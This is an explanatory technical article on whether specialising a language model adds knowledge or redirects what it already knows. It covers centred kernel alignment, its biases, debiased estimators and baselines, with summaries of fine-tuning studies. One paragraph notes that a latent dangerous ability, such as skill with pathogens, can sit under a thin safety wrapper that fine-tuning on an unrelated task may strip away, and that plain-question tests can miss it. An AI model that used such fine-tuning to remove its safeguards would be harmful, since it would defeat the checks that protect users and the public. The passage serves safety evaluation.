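# Does specialising a model add knowledge or redirect what it already knows? Using representation similarity to tell

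## Two explanations for why a specialised model improves

Further training, or fine-tuning, on material from a professional field usually makes a general language model better at that field. For example, in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, an openly licensed model with about seven billion weights (adjustable numbers), on 7.3 million German web documents about medicine. Its average score on four sets of German multiple-choice questions rose from 49.73% to 56.34%. Most of the rise came from anatomy, which gained more than 15 points, while college medicine gained about two.

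The scores don't show what the training did. It may have taught the model anatomical facts it didn't know (acquisition). Or the model may have already known those facts, perhaps from English text, and the training enabled it to use them to answer German exam questions (rerouting).

In *How Does Fine-Tuning Affect Your Model?*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) asked whether fine-tuning gives a model new capabilities or only modulates the ones it has. On artificial tasks, they found that it mostly modulates them, adding a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain intact. A model trained on billions of words of medical text could well behave differently.

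### Inside the model, and the kinds of training

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, commonly a few dozen. A layer's representation of an input is the vector of activations the layer produces for that input. The model uses the last layer's vector to compute a probability for every possible next token.

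Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block moves information between positions in the text. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) use attention patterns to see how a model routes information from token to token. The feed-forward block works on each position separately. It multiplies the incoming vector by one weight matrix, damps the weak results and multiplies what remains by a second matrix. In *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025) follow a common reading of this process as a lookup, in which part of the first matrix responds to a pattern and a matching part of the second adds a piece of information to the vector.

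Some evidence suggests that facts sit mainly in the feed-forward blocks and that attention mainly routes information. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from Alibaba's open Qwen family on 8,000 facts it already had and 8,000 it lacked, all written as questions and answers. When only the attention weights could change, the model learned the question-and-answer format but just 1% of the missing facts. It learned 94% of them when only the feed-forward weights could change. The division is not absolute, since other work finds facts in attention weights as well.

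Kinds of fine-tuning differ in what the model learns from. Continued pre-training uses large amounts of plain text from the field and keeps the original objective of predicting the next token. The survey *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) says the purpose of continued pre-training is to internalise specialised medical information that later training can build on. Supervised fine-tuning uses prompts paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely.

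These differences affect whether acquisition or rerouting is more likely. Reinforcement learning can reward only answers that the model already produces at least occasionally, so rerouting is the natural first guess there. Continued pre-training shows the model many statements, some of which may be new to it. But medical web pages also repeat much of what general web text contains, so knowing the kind of training is not enough to distinguish acquisition from rerouting.

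### What counts as "already there"

"Knowledge" is too vague to test, so the definitions here depend on what a tester can recover from the base model (the model before specialisation). Acquisition means that the specialised model holds information that no method tried could recover from the base model. Rerouting means that the information was recoverable from the base model, and training changed when or how it reaches the output.

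Models can hold many facts that they fail to produce when asked, as Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) show in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and had each model answer every question eight times. A fact counted as encoded if the model got it right more than half the time on at least one of two prompts that reproduced the original passage up to the missing name. It counted as known only if the model got it right more than half the time on each of four ordinary questions, two of which asked for the fact in reverse. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, yet failed to recall 25–33% of them unless they could reason at length before answering.

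Rerouting can improve a model by closing that gap. The gap's size for Wikipedia facts, which developers almost certainly trained on, may be a poor guide to its size for the contents of German clinical pages. Calderon and colleagues also found that larger models mainly encode more facts, so a seven-billion-parameter model like Mistral's has more left to learn.

The recovery method needs a limit. With enough training examples a tester could extract almost any answer from almost any model, and the answer would then have come from the examples. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turn this worry into a quantity. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they ask for the length of the shortest program P that reaches the target with access to the weights:

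C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

The program's length includes any prompt, training data or extra weights it carries, so a prompt and a small fine-tuning run can be compared on the same scale. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested mathematics, translation and following instructions, and on some tasks 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance. Models that had only been pre-trained could also reach strong scores, but getting the best performance from them typically took megabytes or gigabytes. After the developers' later training, far shorter programs were enough. The researchers see no principled cut-off in program length below which an ability counts as already present. Anyone who concludes that training rerouted existing knowledge should therefore say what it takes to recover the ability, such as a prompt or a thousand examples.

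One successful recovery establishes that the base model had the information, but the conclusion that specialising added it rests on failed attempts at recovery, and a better method can overturn it. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) cites work in which models ranked a correct answer above the wrong ones but did not generate it even with extensive sampling. A tester who relied on sampling alone would have classified those facts as new to the model.

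### Four outcomes of training

Training can change a model in ways that are neither acquisition nor rerouting. In the clearest case of rerouting, the model makes better use of knowledge it already has. For example, the base model could complete a textbook sentence about a drug but failed the exam question, while the specialised model gets both right.

A model acquires knowledge in the ordinary sense when it stores new information and uses it. The facts that Kaplan and colleagues taught through the feed-forward weights are an example, at least for questions in the form used in training.

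A model can also store new knowledge and fail to use it. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) taught Meta's Llama-3.1-8B invented words for familiar concepts while training only small add-ons in its early layers. The model answered 97% of direct and reworded questions correctly, but only about 41% of those that required using the word in a new kind of context. With add-ons in every layer, it answered 85% of the new-context questions correctly. An exam that required using the words in new kinds of context would have missed most of what the early layers had learned.

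Finally, training may change only style or format. In a follow-up to the German study, *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) tracked eight Qwen models through continued pre-training. An AI judge's preference for the models' answers reached 90% of its eventual gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, whereas accuracy on multiple-choice questions took 3.5 billion. Only six models allowed a direct comparison, and the difference falls just short of conventional significance (p = 0.06). Still, scores for clarity and engagement levelled off early while scores for factuality kept climbing, so a model's style can improve before its medical knowledge does.

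There is no sharp line between a change in style and better use of existing knowledge. If a test accepts only a single letter as an answer, a model that learns to answer with single letters will score higher without learning any new medicine.

One training run can produce several of these outcomes for different facts. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the codes for 800 terms from a standard catalogue of symptoms and signs, in which ataxia is HP:0001251. The model gave 2.8% of the codes correctly beforehand and learned 71.9% over twenty passes through the data. They had also sampled fifty answers per term before training. The model learned 98.4% of the terms for which at least one of those answers was right, and 69.7% of the other terms, taking on average about three passes for the first group and eleven for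 the second.

These percentages imply that fewer than a tenth of the terms had left any trace in the samples, so most of the gain counts as acquisition by this test. But arbitrary codes make that result more likely, because a model can't work out a code like HP:0001251 from other things it has stored, as it often can with an answer about anatomy.

The answer can also differ by layer. Weight grafting copies chosen weights from the specialised model into the base model to find which ones carry a new fact. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) reports two routes by which the model retrieves such a fact. In some cases it was enough to use the fine-tuned weights at the words that name the subject, where the model attaches information to the name early and carries it forward. In others it was enough to use them at the last word before the answer, where later layers recalled the fact from a representation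 that did not contain it. An early layer may therefore process a sentence much as before while a later one supplies something new.

### From high similarity to rerouting

A model's behaviour alone doesn't show whether training added knowledge or redirected existing knowledge, so researchers compare its internal representations before and after training. The usual tool is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely the similarities between inputs in one set of representations match those in the other. Scores usually range from 0 to 1.

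1. If fine-tuning had given the model new knowledge of a field, it would have changed how the model represents inputs from that field.
2. CKA would have registered the change.
3. CKA between the base and the specialised model stayed high on such inputs while performance rose.
4. So the specialised model is using existing knowledge differently.

Published studies have used similar reasoning with other measures. Tanwar and colleagues ran medical articles through general models and their medical versions. They found that largely the same feed-forward units were active in both and that the weights were very similar, and concluded that fine-tuning essentially preserves the original representation. Li and colleagues found that the task information they could read out of each layer changed mostly in the later ones, and inferred that fine-tuning leaves core capabilities unchanged.

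The argument depends mostly on premises 1 and 2, which can both be tested experimentally. Even if they hold, the conclusion is too strong. Together with premise 3 they rule out new knowledge, but they don't rule out a change in answer format, which could also raise the score without changing the representations. Tanwar and colleagues' figures suggest how large that effect can be. When they removed the weight changes of fine-tuning from a medical Llama model, its score on CareQA, a test with four options per question, fell from 67.8% to 9.4%, well below the 25% or so expected from blind guessing. The model had most likely stopped giving answers in a form the test can mark. The same study also found that fine-tuning wrote mostly new directions into the feed-forward blocks while strengthening existing ones in attention, which complicates the claim that representations are preserved.

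Comparing models layer by layer might work better than using a single score, because layers have different roles. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that early layers deal mainly with word forms and grammar, middle layers combine context and retrieve information, and late layers prepare the output. These are tendencies, and the roles overlap considerably. In the 28-layer model studied in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), attention to the name of a question's subject peaked between layers 12 and 24. If layers divide the work in this way, the two explanations predict different patterns of similarity across layers.

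| Layers | If the model acquired knowledge | If training rerouted knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Change where the field uses words that had no meaning for the base model; otherwise little | Almost no change |
| Middle | Terms from the field change their representation, because new information attaches to them | Terms keep their representation, though attention may draw on different words |
| Late | Change, as new facts reach the output | Most of the change falls here |

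This scheme is least reliable in the late layers, because new facts may be stored there. Well-known studies of model editing located stored facts in middle feed-forward layers. But *In-Cell Learning* (2026), which allowed the weights to move only slightly, found that late feed-forward layers absorbed new facts while early and middle ones did no better than chance. Ramnauth and Scassellati also found late layers better than early ones for new facts, and the advantage in wider use of those facts appeared in all five models they tried. Rerouting therefore predicts a similarity profile that stays flat and then dips at the end, and so does acquisition if the facts are stored in late layers.

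### What hangs on the answer

If a base model already has most of the knowledge a hospital needs, a better prompt or a short round of training may bring it out. If it doesn't, the options are long training or giving the model the relevant documents with each question. In their follow-up study, Doll and colleagues doubt that continued pre-training alone is the best tool where factual precision matters most, and they recommend adding retrieval from curated medical sources.

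The distinction matters for safety because a dangerous ability may already be latent in the base model. Jain and colleagues found that a few steps of further training could revive an ability hidden under a wrapper, and warned that fine-tuning on a seemingly unrelated task could accidentally remove a safety wrapper. If a specialised model's skill with pathogens came from rerouting, the base model already carried the risk, and a test that relied on plain questions would have missed it.

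The two explanations also differ over what a model will forget, because learning new facts makes it lose others, while rerouting existing knowledge largely avoids this. Kaplan and colleagues found that accuracy on facts outside the training set fell by about 15 points as their model learned new facts, but held steady when they trained it only on facts it already knew. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi saw similar losses in a second experiment, which used codes from a catalogue of gene functions. Of the 43 codes the model got right at the start, it got 24 wrong at some point during training. The risk of this was about a tenth as high for codes included in the training data as for the rest.

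## Computing centred kernel alignment before and after fine-tuning

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed centred kernel alignment to compare neural networks and applied it mainly to separately trained image networks. Comparing a language model with its fine-tuned version is simpler because both have the same layers and the same number of activations in each layer.

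### The procedure

1. Fix a set of n test inputs, for example 2,000 medical questions. Both models must receive exactly the same text.
2. Run the base model and the specialised model on every input, without training either.
3. At each layer, save one vector per input. Stacked up, the base model's vectors form a matrix X with n rows and p columns, and the specialised model's form a matrix Y of the same size. The number p is the layer's width, which is 4,096 in Mistral-7B.
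4. Centre both matrices by subtracting from each column its mean over the inputs. Whatever all the inputs have in common drops out.
5. Form the Gram matrices XXᵀ and YYᵀ. These are n-by-n tables in which the entry for inputs i and j is the dot product of their two vectors. It is large when the model represents the two inputs alike.
6. Compute one number for how well the two tables agree.
7. Repeat for every layer and plot the scores from first to last. The result is the layer profile.

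Small differences in set-up can look like effects of training. The score can fall for reasons unrelated to knowledge if one model runs at lower numerical precision, or if its developers added medical words to its vocabulary so that it splits the text into different tokens.

The profile is also cumulative. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running vector and passes on the sum, so a change that enters at layer 12 remains at layer 20. A profile that drops at layer 12 and stays low may reflect changed weights in that one layer. To see where changes enter, a tester can also save what each attention and feed-forward block adds. The two kinds of recording can differ considerably. In image networks that also use running sums, Kornblith and colleagues found that the sums resembled one another across layers while the activations inside the blocks did not.

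### The formula

For centred X and Y, the linear version of the score is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. These are p-by-p matrices and not the Gram matrices of step 5, but the result is the same, because ‖YᵀX‖² equals the sum, over all pairs of inputs, of the entry in XXᵀ times the matching entry in YYᵀ. The score is therefore the cosine similarity between the two tables, treated as long lists of numbers. It is 1 when the tables are proportional. The p-by-p route saves memory when there are many inputs: with 10,000 of them a Gram matrix has 100 million entries, against about 17 million at a width of 4,096.

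The general version replaces the dot product with a kernel, which is any suitable function that assigns a similarity to two vectors. Let K and L hold the kernel values for every pair of inputs in the base and specialised model, and let H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ be the matrix that does the centring. Then

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) is a statistic for testing whether two sets of variables are independent. HSIC grows when either model's activations grow, and the division cancels this effect. With K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, the formula reduces to the linear one. The usual alternative is the Gaussian (RBF) kernel, exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²), which gives weight only to nearby inputs when σ is small. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs, and the two kernels gave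 similar results in most of their experiments.

### Rotation and scaling

Rotating or reflecting all of a layer's vectors together leaves linear CKA unchanged, and so does multiplying them all by the same positive number. If U is a rotation or reflection, then UUᵀ = I, so (XU)(XU)ᵀ = XXᵀ and the Gram matrix stays the same. Scaling X by α multiplies both the numerator and denominator of CKA by α², so the factors cancel.

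Kornblith and colleagues wanted both properties. The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, and reordering them is a special case of the transformations that U covers. Rotating the inputs of a linear network does not change how gradient descent trains it, but stretching them in one direction does.

For the same reason, they did not want a score that ignores every invertible linear map, as older measures based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA) do. Such a map can stretch one direction a thousandfold and shrink another. They proved that such a measure gives the same score to every full-rank representation with at least as many neurons as inputs, so it can't distinguish between full-rank representations of 2,000 prompts in a layer 4,096 neurons wide. They also argued that the stretch carries information, since networks trained from different random starts develop similar directions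 of large variation.

To test the choice, they trained ten image networks with the same design but different starting weights, then looked for the layer in one network most similar to each layer in another. The most similar layer was the corresponding one 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, and between 1.4% and 15.1% of the time with CCA and its variants. For Transformers, the design behind today's language models, all the measures they tried gave reasonable results. Matching layers across networks is a coarser task than detecting that a layer has gained some facts about anatomy, so the test supports using CKA but doesn't show that it would detect new knowledge.

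Ignoring rotation also creates a problem specific to fine-tuning. Unlike two separately trained networks, a base model and its fine-tuned version have their neurons in the same order. If training rotated a layer's entire output, CKA would stay at 1, although the later layers could no longer use that output unless they had changed to match. A tester can check for this by computing the cosine similarity between the two models' vectors for each input.

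### Four prompts by hand

Suppose the test inputs are four prompts that each state a diagnosis. Prompts 1 and 2 come from cardiology, and prompts 3 and 4 from dermatology. The diagnosis is correct in prompts 1 and 3 and wrong in 2 and 4. The base model's layer has a single feature, a = (1, 1, −1, −1), which marks the field. The specialised model keeps this feature and adds a weaker one, 0.5·b, where b = (1, −1, 1, −1) marks whether the diagnosis is correct.

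Both features average zero, so centring changes nothing. X is the column a, and Y has the columns a and 0.5·b. Since a·a = 4, b·b = 4 and a·b = 0:

- YᵀX has the entries 4 and 0, so ‖YᵀX‖² = 16.
- XᵀX is the single number 4, so its norm is 4.
- YᵀY has 4 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is √(16 + 1) = √17.

CKA = 16 / (4 · √17) = 0.970

The Gram matrices show why the score is high. In the base model, prompt 1 has similarities of 1, 1, −1 and −1 with the four prompts. In the specialised model these are 1.25, 0.75, −0.75 and −1.25, so each keeps its sign and changes by 0.25.

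Yet the base model's layer represents prompts 1 and 2 identically, so no classifier that uses this layer alone could tell the right diagnosis from the wrong one. In the specialised model, the sign of the second feature separates them perfectly. The layer has gained exactly the information that a medical exam tests, and the score has fallen by 0.03. (The base model may still hold that information in another layer.)

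Adding c·b gives a score of 1/√(1 + c⁴). The score falls from 0.71 at c = 1 to 0.24 at c = 2 because CKA weights a feature by how much it varies, regardless of what the feature is useful for.

### Which token to record

A prompt of 100 tokens yields 100 vectors at each layer, but step 3 uses only one. For models that read from left to right, the last token's vector is a common choice because it is the only one that can include information from the whole prompt, and the model uses it to predict the next token. Ogawa, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) chose it for these reasons in *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning*, where they used CKA to decide which layers of a model to fine-tune. However, in late layers this vector largely reflects the next word. If training teaches the model to open its answers differently, the vector will change even if the medical knowledge behind those answers has not.

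Averaging over all tokens dilutes this effect, but it includes early positions, whose representations don't reflect the rest of the prompt. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, compared the two options in Qwen3-14B. They used CKA to measure how well the model's representations of 1,024 image captions matched an image model's representations of the pictures. Averaging over the prompt tokens did no better than using the best individual tokens near the end of the prompt. Averaging over 128 tokens that the model then generated scored 0.410, which was higher than the score for any individual token and the 0.184 for the averaged prompt.

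Generated text complicates a comparison before and after fine-tuning because the two models would write different answers, and the score would mix differences in wording with differences in representation. A tester could give both models the same answer, but at least one of them would then be processing text it had not written. Wang and colleagues found that when Qwen3 processed another model's answers, the match with the pictures first rose and then fell as they averaged over more tokens, possibly because the other model had made factual mistakes.

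Treating every token as a separate row gives far more data, since 200 prompts of 100 tokens produce 20,000 rows. But tokens from the same prompt are not independent, and many of the similarities will only reflect that two tokens are the same word. Fine-tuning rarely affects that kind of similarity.

Using only the last token of the medical term may work best for testing whether the model acquired new knowledge. In the weight-grafting experiments, some new facts entered where the text names their subject, so a vector from the end of the prompt might contain little information about them.

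### Which inputs, and how many

A CKA score measures similarity on the inputs used to compute it and may not carry over to others. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, computed CKA for pairs drawn from 64 image models on 23 datasets. Pairs that were relatively similar on one dataset tended to be relatively similar on another, with an average correlation of 0.756. But similarities on the medical datasets, including one of retina scans, correlated weakly with those on almost all the other datasets. If language models behave similarly, a high score on general text is weak evidence of similarity on medical text.

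New knowledge should appear on inputs from the specialist field. General inputs, such as news or encyclopedia articles, show how much the training disturbed everything else. If similarity drops on both, that suggests a broad change, perhaps in answer style or from too high a learning rate. A drop on medical inputs alone would be expected if the model acquired medical knowledge, although rerouting confined to medicine would produce it too.

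If one set mixes medical and non-medical inputs, the largest difference among them is whether they are medical. Both models represent that difference, so the score would be high for the same reason as in the four-prompt example, hiding what the tester is looking for. If all the inputs come from one speciality, that difference is constant and centring removes it. It also helps if the inputs vary in whatever the training may have added. Pairs of statements that differ only in whether the diagnosis is right are more likely to expose a feature like b than a thousand random sentences from a textbook.

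Ciernik and colleagues found that linear CKA scores stabilised at about 10,000 images. CKA with a Gaussian kernel narrow enough to measure local structure needed 30,000, and even then its scores varied slightly more between random subsets. Their images came from a thousand categories, so a single medical speciality may need fewer. A tester can find the number needed by computing the score on larger and larger subsets until it stabilises.

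### Linear or local measures

Linear CKA depends mostly on how a model arranges its inputs at large scale, while local measures depend only on which inputs lie closest together. The simplest local measure is mutual k-nearest neighbours, which finds the k nearest neighbours of each input in each model and computes the average share that the two lists have in common.

Centred kernel nearest-neighbour alignment (CKNNA) applies the CKA formula to neighbours only. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, define it in a form equivalent to this:

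CKNNA = ⟨H(A∘K)H, H(A∘L)H⟩ / (‖H(M∘K)H‖ · ‖H(N∘L)H‖)

M is a table whose entry in row i, column j is 1 if input j is among the k nearest neighbours of input i in the base model, and 0 otherwise. N is the same table for the specialised model. The sign ∘ means multiplying two tables entry by entry, so A = M∘N keeps only the pairs that are neighbours in both models. The brackets ⟨ , ⟩ mean multiplying two tables entry by entry and summing the results.

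Local measures suit a model that has learned about a few dozen drugs, because those drugs may get new neighbours while the overall arrangement of medical topics barely moves. But a local measure can also miss new information. In the four-prompt example, prompt 1's nearest neighbour is prompt 2 in both models. The distance between them grows from 0 to 1 with training, but prompt 3 is still farther away, at 2. With k = 1, the share of common neighbours is therefore 1, and it would fall only if the new feature were stronger than the old one. Linear CKA did drop, to 0.970, so it makes sense to report both a local and a global measure.

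### How few inputs inflate the score

With wide layers and few inputs, the standard formula gives high scores to representations that have nothing in common. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for unrelated random matrices with n rows and with p₁ and p₂ columns:

CKA ≈ p₁p₂ / √((p₁² + (n + 1)p₁) · (p₂² + (n + 1)p₂))

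Fine-tuning leaves the width of a layer unchanged, so p₁ = p₂ = p and the expression reduces to p/(p + n + 1). For a width of 4,096 and 200 inputs, this is 4,096/4,297, or 0.95.

The inflation comes from the diagonals of the Gram matrices. Each diagonal entry is the dot product of an input's vector with itself, so it is always positive, and with p independent random features of variance 1 it is about p. The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two matrices. The n diagonal products add about np² to it even if the models are unrelated, while the off-diagonal products are as often negative as positive and cancel out. In the denominator, each matrix is multiplied by itself in the same way, so the off-diagonal products are squares and don't cancel. The denominator is therefore about np² + n(n + 1)p, and the ratio is p/(p + n + 1).

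This assumes that the activations are isotropic, meaning they vary equally in every direction. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. For normally distributed activations with the same spread in both models, the same algebra works if we replace p with an effective dimension D = (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the principal directions. D equals p if all the variances are equal, and 1 if only one direction varies.

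| Number of inputs | D = 4,096 | D = 100 | D = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

So 0.95 is a worst case for a layer of that width. But D can differ between layers, and the inflation changes with it, so a bump or dip in a layer profile may reflect only a change in effective dimension.

The problem remains when the two models have something in common. Gröger and colleagues constructed pairs of representations that share part of their signal, and proved that with a fixed number of inputs the score climbs towards 1 as the layers get wider, whatever the true value. By the algebra above, a true value of 0.25 would come out at about 0.96 with 200 inputs and 4,096 isotropic features, compared with 0.95 for unrelated features. A small test set on a wide model therefore produces the high score that the argument for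 rerouting relies on.

Murphy and colleagues demonstrated the effect by comparing a random matrix of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with other random matrices of 10 to 250,000 columns. The uncorrected score rose with the number of columns, while a corrected one stayed near zero. When both matrices have 1,024 columns, their formula gives an uncorrected score of 0.50. They then compared image networks with brain scans of people looking at 720 pictures. Shuffling the scans so that each was paired with the wrong picture lowered the uncorrected score only slightly but reduced the corrected score to zero. They did not study fine-tuned language models, but the same arithmetic applies to them.

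This inflation has little effect on neighbour measures. Gröger and colleagues showed that, for n inputs and k neighbours, unrelated representations of any width share on average k/(n − 1) of their neighbours. With 1,024 inputs and 10 neighbours, that is about 0.01.

### The debiased estimator

Since the diagonal causes the trouble, the correction starts by removing it. Set the diagonals of K and L to zero, call the results K̃ and L̃, and replace HSIC with

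HSICᵤ(K, L) = [ tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 · 1ᵀK̃L̃1 / (n − 2) ] / (n(n − 3))

Here 1 is a column of n ones, so 1ᵀK̃1 is the sum of all the entries in K̃. The first term compares the two tables, and the other two do the centring, which needs a different form once the diagonal is removed. Debiased CKA replaces all three HSIC terms in the original formula with HSICᵤ. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is close to zero for unrelated representations, so small negative values are normal.

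In the four-prompt example, debiased CKA is 0.971, almost the same as before. The score is high because a is strong, and correcting for the number of inputs doesn't change that.

Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, found that the debiased estimator can also come out far too low, even for perfectly aligned representations, when both the inputs and the neurons are samples. This is normal in brain research. In a language model the tester can record every activation in a layer, so the problem arises mainly when someone keeps a random subset to save disk space.

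Other processing steps also affect the score. Wang and colleagues, who used the debiased version, first clipped unusually large activations and scaled every vector to length 1. Such steps are reasonable as long as researchers apply them identically to both models and report them in the published method.

### Zeros that centring creates

A score can also be far too low for purely technical reasons. Ogawa and colleagues encountered this with RoBERTa, which puts a classification token in front of every text and uses that token's vector to represent the whole text. Before the first layer, the vector is the same for every input because the token has not yet received any information from the text. The mean over the inputs therefore equals that vector, and centring, which subtracts the mean, leaves a matrix of zeros.

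CKA is then 0/0, which is undefined, but in practice the calculation gave a similarity near 0. This made the first layer appear to transform its input more than any other layer. Fine-tuning the model with and without that layer gave results that differed by less than 0.2 percentage points on average.

Ogawa and colleagues compared each layer's input with its output, but a comparison before and after fine-tuning would fail at the same point. X and Y would both be zero there, so the layer profile could show a large change where training had changed nothing.

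In models that read from left to right, the first token cannot draw on anything that follows it, so if every prompt begins with the same start marker, that position has the same vector for all inputs at every layer. If every prompt ends with the same marker, the last token's vector is also the same for all inputs before the first layer. The four prompts have the same problem if the two from dermatology are removed, because a is then constant and the base model's centred matrix is zero. Printing ‖XᵀX‖ and ‖YᵀY‖ next to each score will reveal all of these cases.

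### Baselines

The easiest baseline to compute uses shuffled data. The tester leaves the rows of X in place, shuffles the rows of Y so that the two no longer match by input, and recomputes the score. With the debiased estimator, the result should be near zero. With the uncorrected one, it shows how much of the original score any two sets of vectors with these dimensions would have reached.

Gröger and colleagues turn repeated shuffles into a permutation null, a distribution of scores for the case in which the two representations have nothing to do with each other. They recommend at least 200 shuffles. If R is the number of shuffles and s the observed score, then

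p-value = (1 + number of shuffled scores ≥ s) / (R + 1)

With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. They also rescale the score itself. They sort the observed and shuffled scores together, take the value τ that sits 95% of the way up the list, and compute

calibrated score = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

If the observed score is 0.97 and τ is 0.95, the calibrated score is 0.40. For CKA, this procedure gives nearly the same values as the debiased estimator, but it also works for measures that have no correction formula of their own, such as CKNNA.

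The shuffles must preserve any groups in the data. If the test set contains ten questions about each of 200 patients, the questions about one patient have similar representations in both models. Shuffling all 2,000 freely would destroy that structure and make the null scores too easy to exceed. The tester should shuffle questions within each patient or swap whole sets of questions between patients.

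Picking the highest-scoring pair of layers also requires a correction. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores will be well above their average. Gröger and colleagues therefore shuffle repeatedly, applying each shuffle to all layers and recording the highest score, then compare the observed maximum with the maxima from the shuffles.

Calibration can change published results substantially. Earlier work found that language models and image models represent the world more similarly as they improve. When Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis on 204 pairs of models, calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For mutual nearest neighbours, the correlation barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84.

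A fine-tuned model is still mostly the same network as the base model, though, so it will almost always score far above the shuffled baseline. To tell whether a score of, say, 0.93 reflects more change than training of this length causes anyway, the tester needs a second fine-tuning run.

One option is to repeat the medical training with another random seed, which changes the order of the examples. The difference between the two layer profiles shows how much the scores vary by chance. The two medical models can also be compared directly. If a layer scores 0.98 between them and 0.93 between each of them and the base model, training moved that layer in a repeatable way. If they are no closer to each other than to the base model, much of the movement was probably random drift.

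The other option is to train on the same amount of unrelated text, such as recipes, with the same learning rate. If the recipe model also scores 0.93 on medical inputs, the drop can't be attributed to the medical content. If it scores 0.99, something about the medical text caused the difference, whether it added facts or changed how the model uses facts it already had.

These runs take much more compute than shuffling. Gröger and colleagues ran 200 shuffles of one pair of layers in 20 milliseconds on an old graphics card, whereas a second round of continued pre-training doubles the training compute. If that isn't feasible, two short runs, one on medical text and one on recipes, at least allow a like-for-like comparison.

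## What layer-by-layer comparisons of specialised models have found

Early comparisons of language models before and after fine-tuning used BERT, a text-reading model that Google released in 2018. *What Happens to BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues, 2020) examined how BERT's layers changed when it learned a task. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (Touchent and de la Clergerie, 2026) cites the study for the finding that training mainly changed the top layers, those nearest the output, and left the lower ones stable. Tanwar and colleagues add that the model kept its core linguistic features while it learned new ones for the task.

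Change confined to the top layers is what we would expect if specialising a model redirects what it already knows. But a model needs little new information about the world to learn to sort sentences into categories, so the result may not hold for a model trained on billions of words of medical text.

### Change near the output

General instruction tuning produces the same pattern in much larger models. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared base and fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of four models from the open OLMo 2 family, with 1 to 32 billion weights. The study averaged each layer's vectors over all the tokens in a text and computed linear CKA on samples of 1,000 texts from tests of general knowledge, mathematics, code and other skills. In the 32-billion-weight model, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94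 at the last layer.

Some of this pattern may come from the measurement. Zhao and colleagues used the uncorrected formula, which can give unrelated representations a score of 0.80 with 1,000 inputs and a layer 4,096 wide. They also found that, in both the base and fine-tuned models, the vectors spread over far fewer directions in the last fifth of the layers. The formula inflates the score less when the vectors spread over fewer directions, so the score could dip in those layers even if training had changed every layer equally.

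Zhao and colleagues infer that the last layers overwrite old information, while the middle layers store new knowledge alongside what the model already knew. Elsewhere in the paper, they place the knowledge needed for a new task in the late layers. CKA can't show which account is right, because it doesn't identify what a layer has gained or lost. Swapping blocks of layers between the two models doesn't settle the question either, since in the 13-billion-weight model it changed accuracy on a general-knowledge test by only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues saw larger effects when they trained small added matrices in only some of the layers. The 7-billion-weight model scored 37.5% on school mathematics problems with matrices in a single block of intermediate layers, compared with 28% with matrices in every layer. This suggests where training best improves a skill, but not where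 the model stores knowledge.

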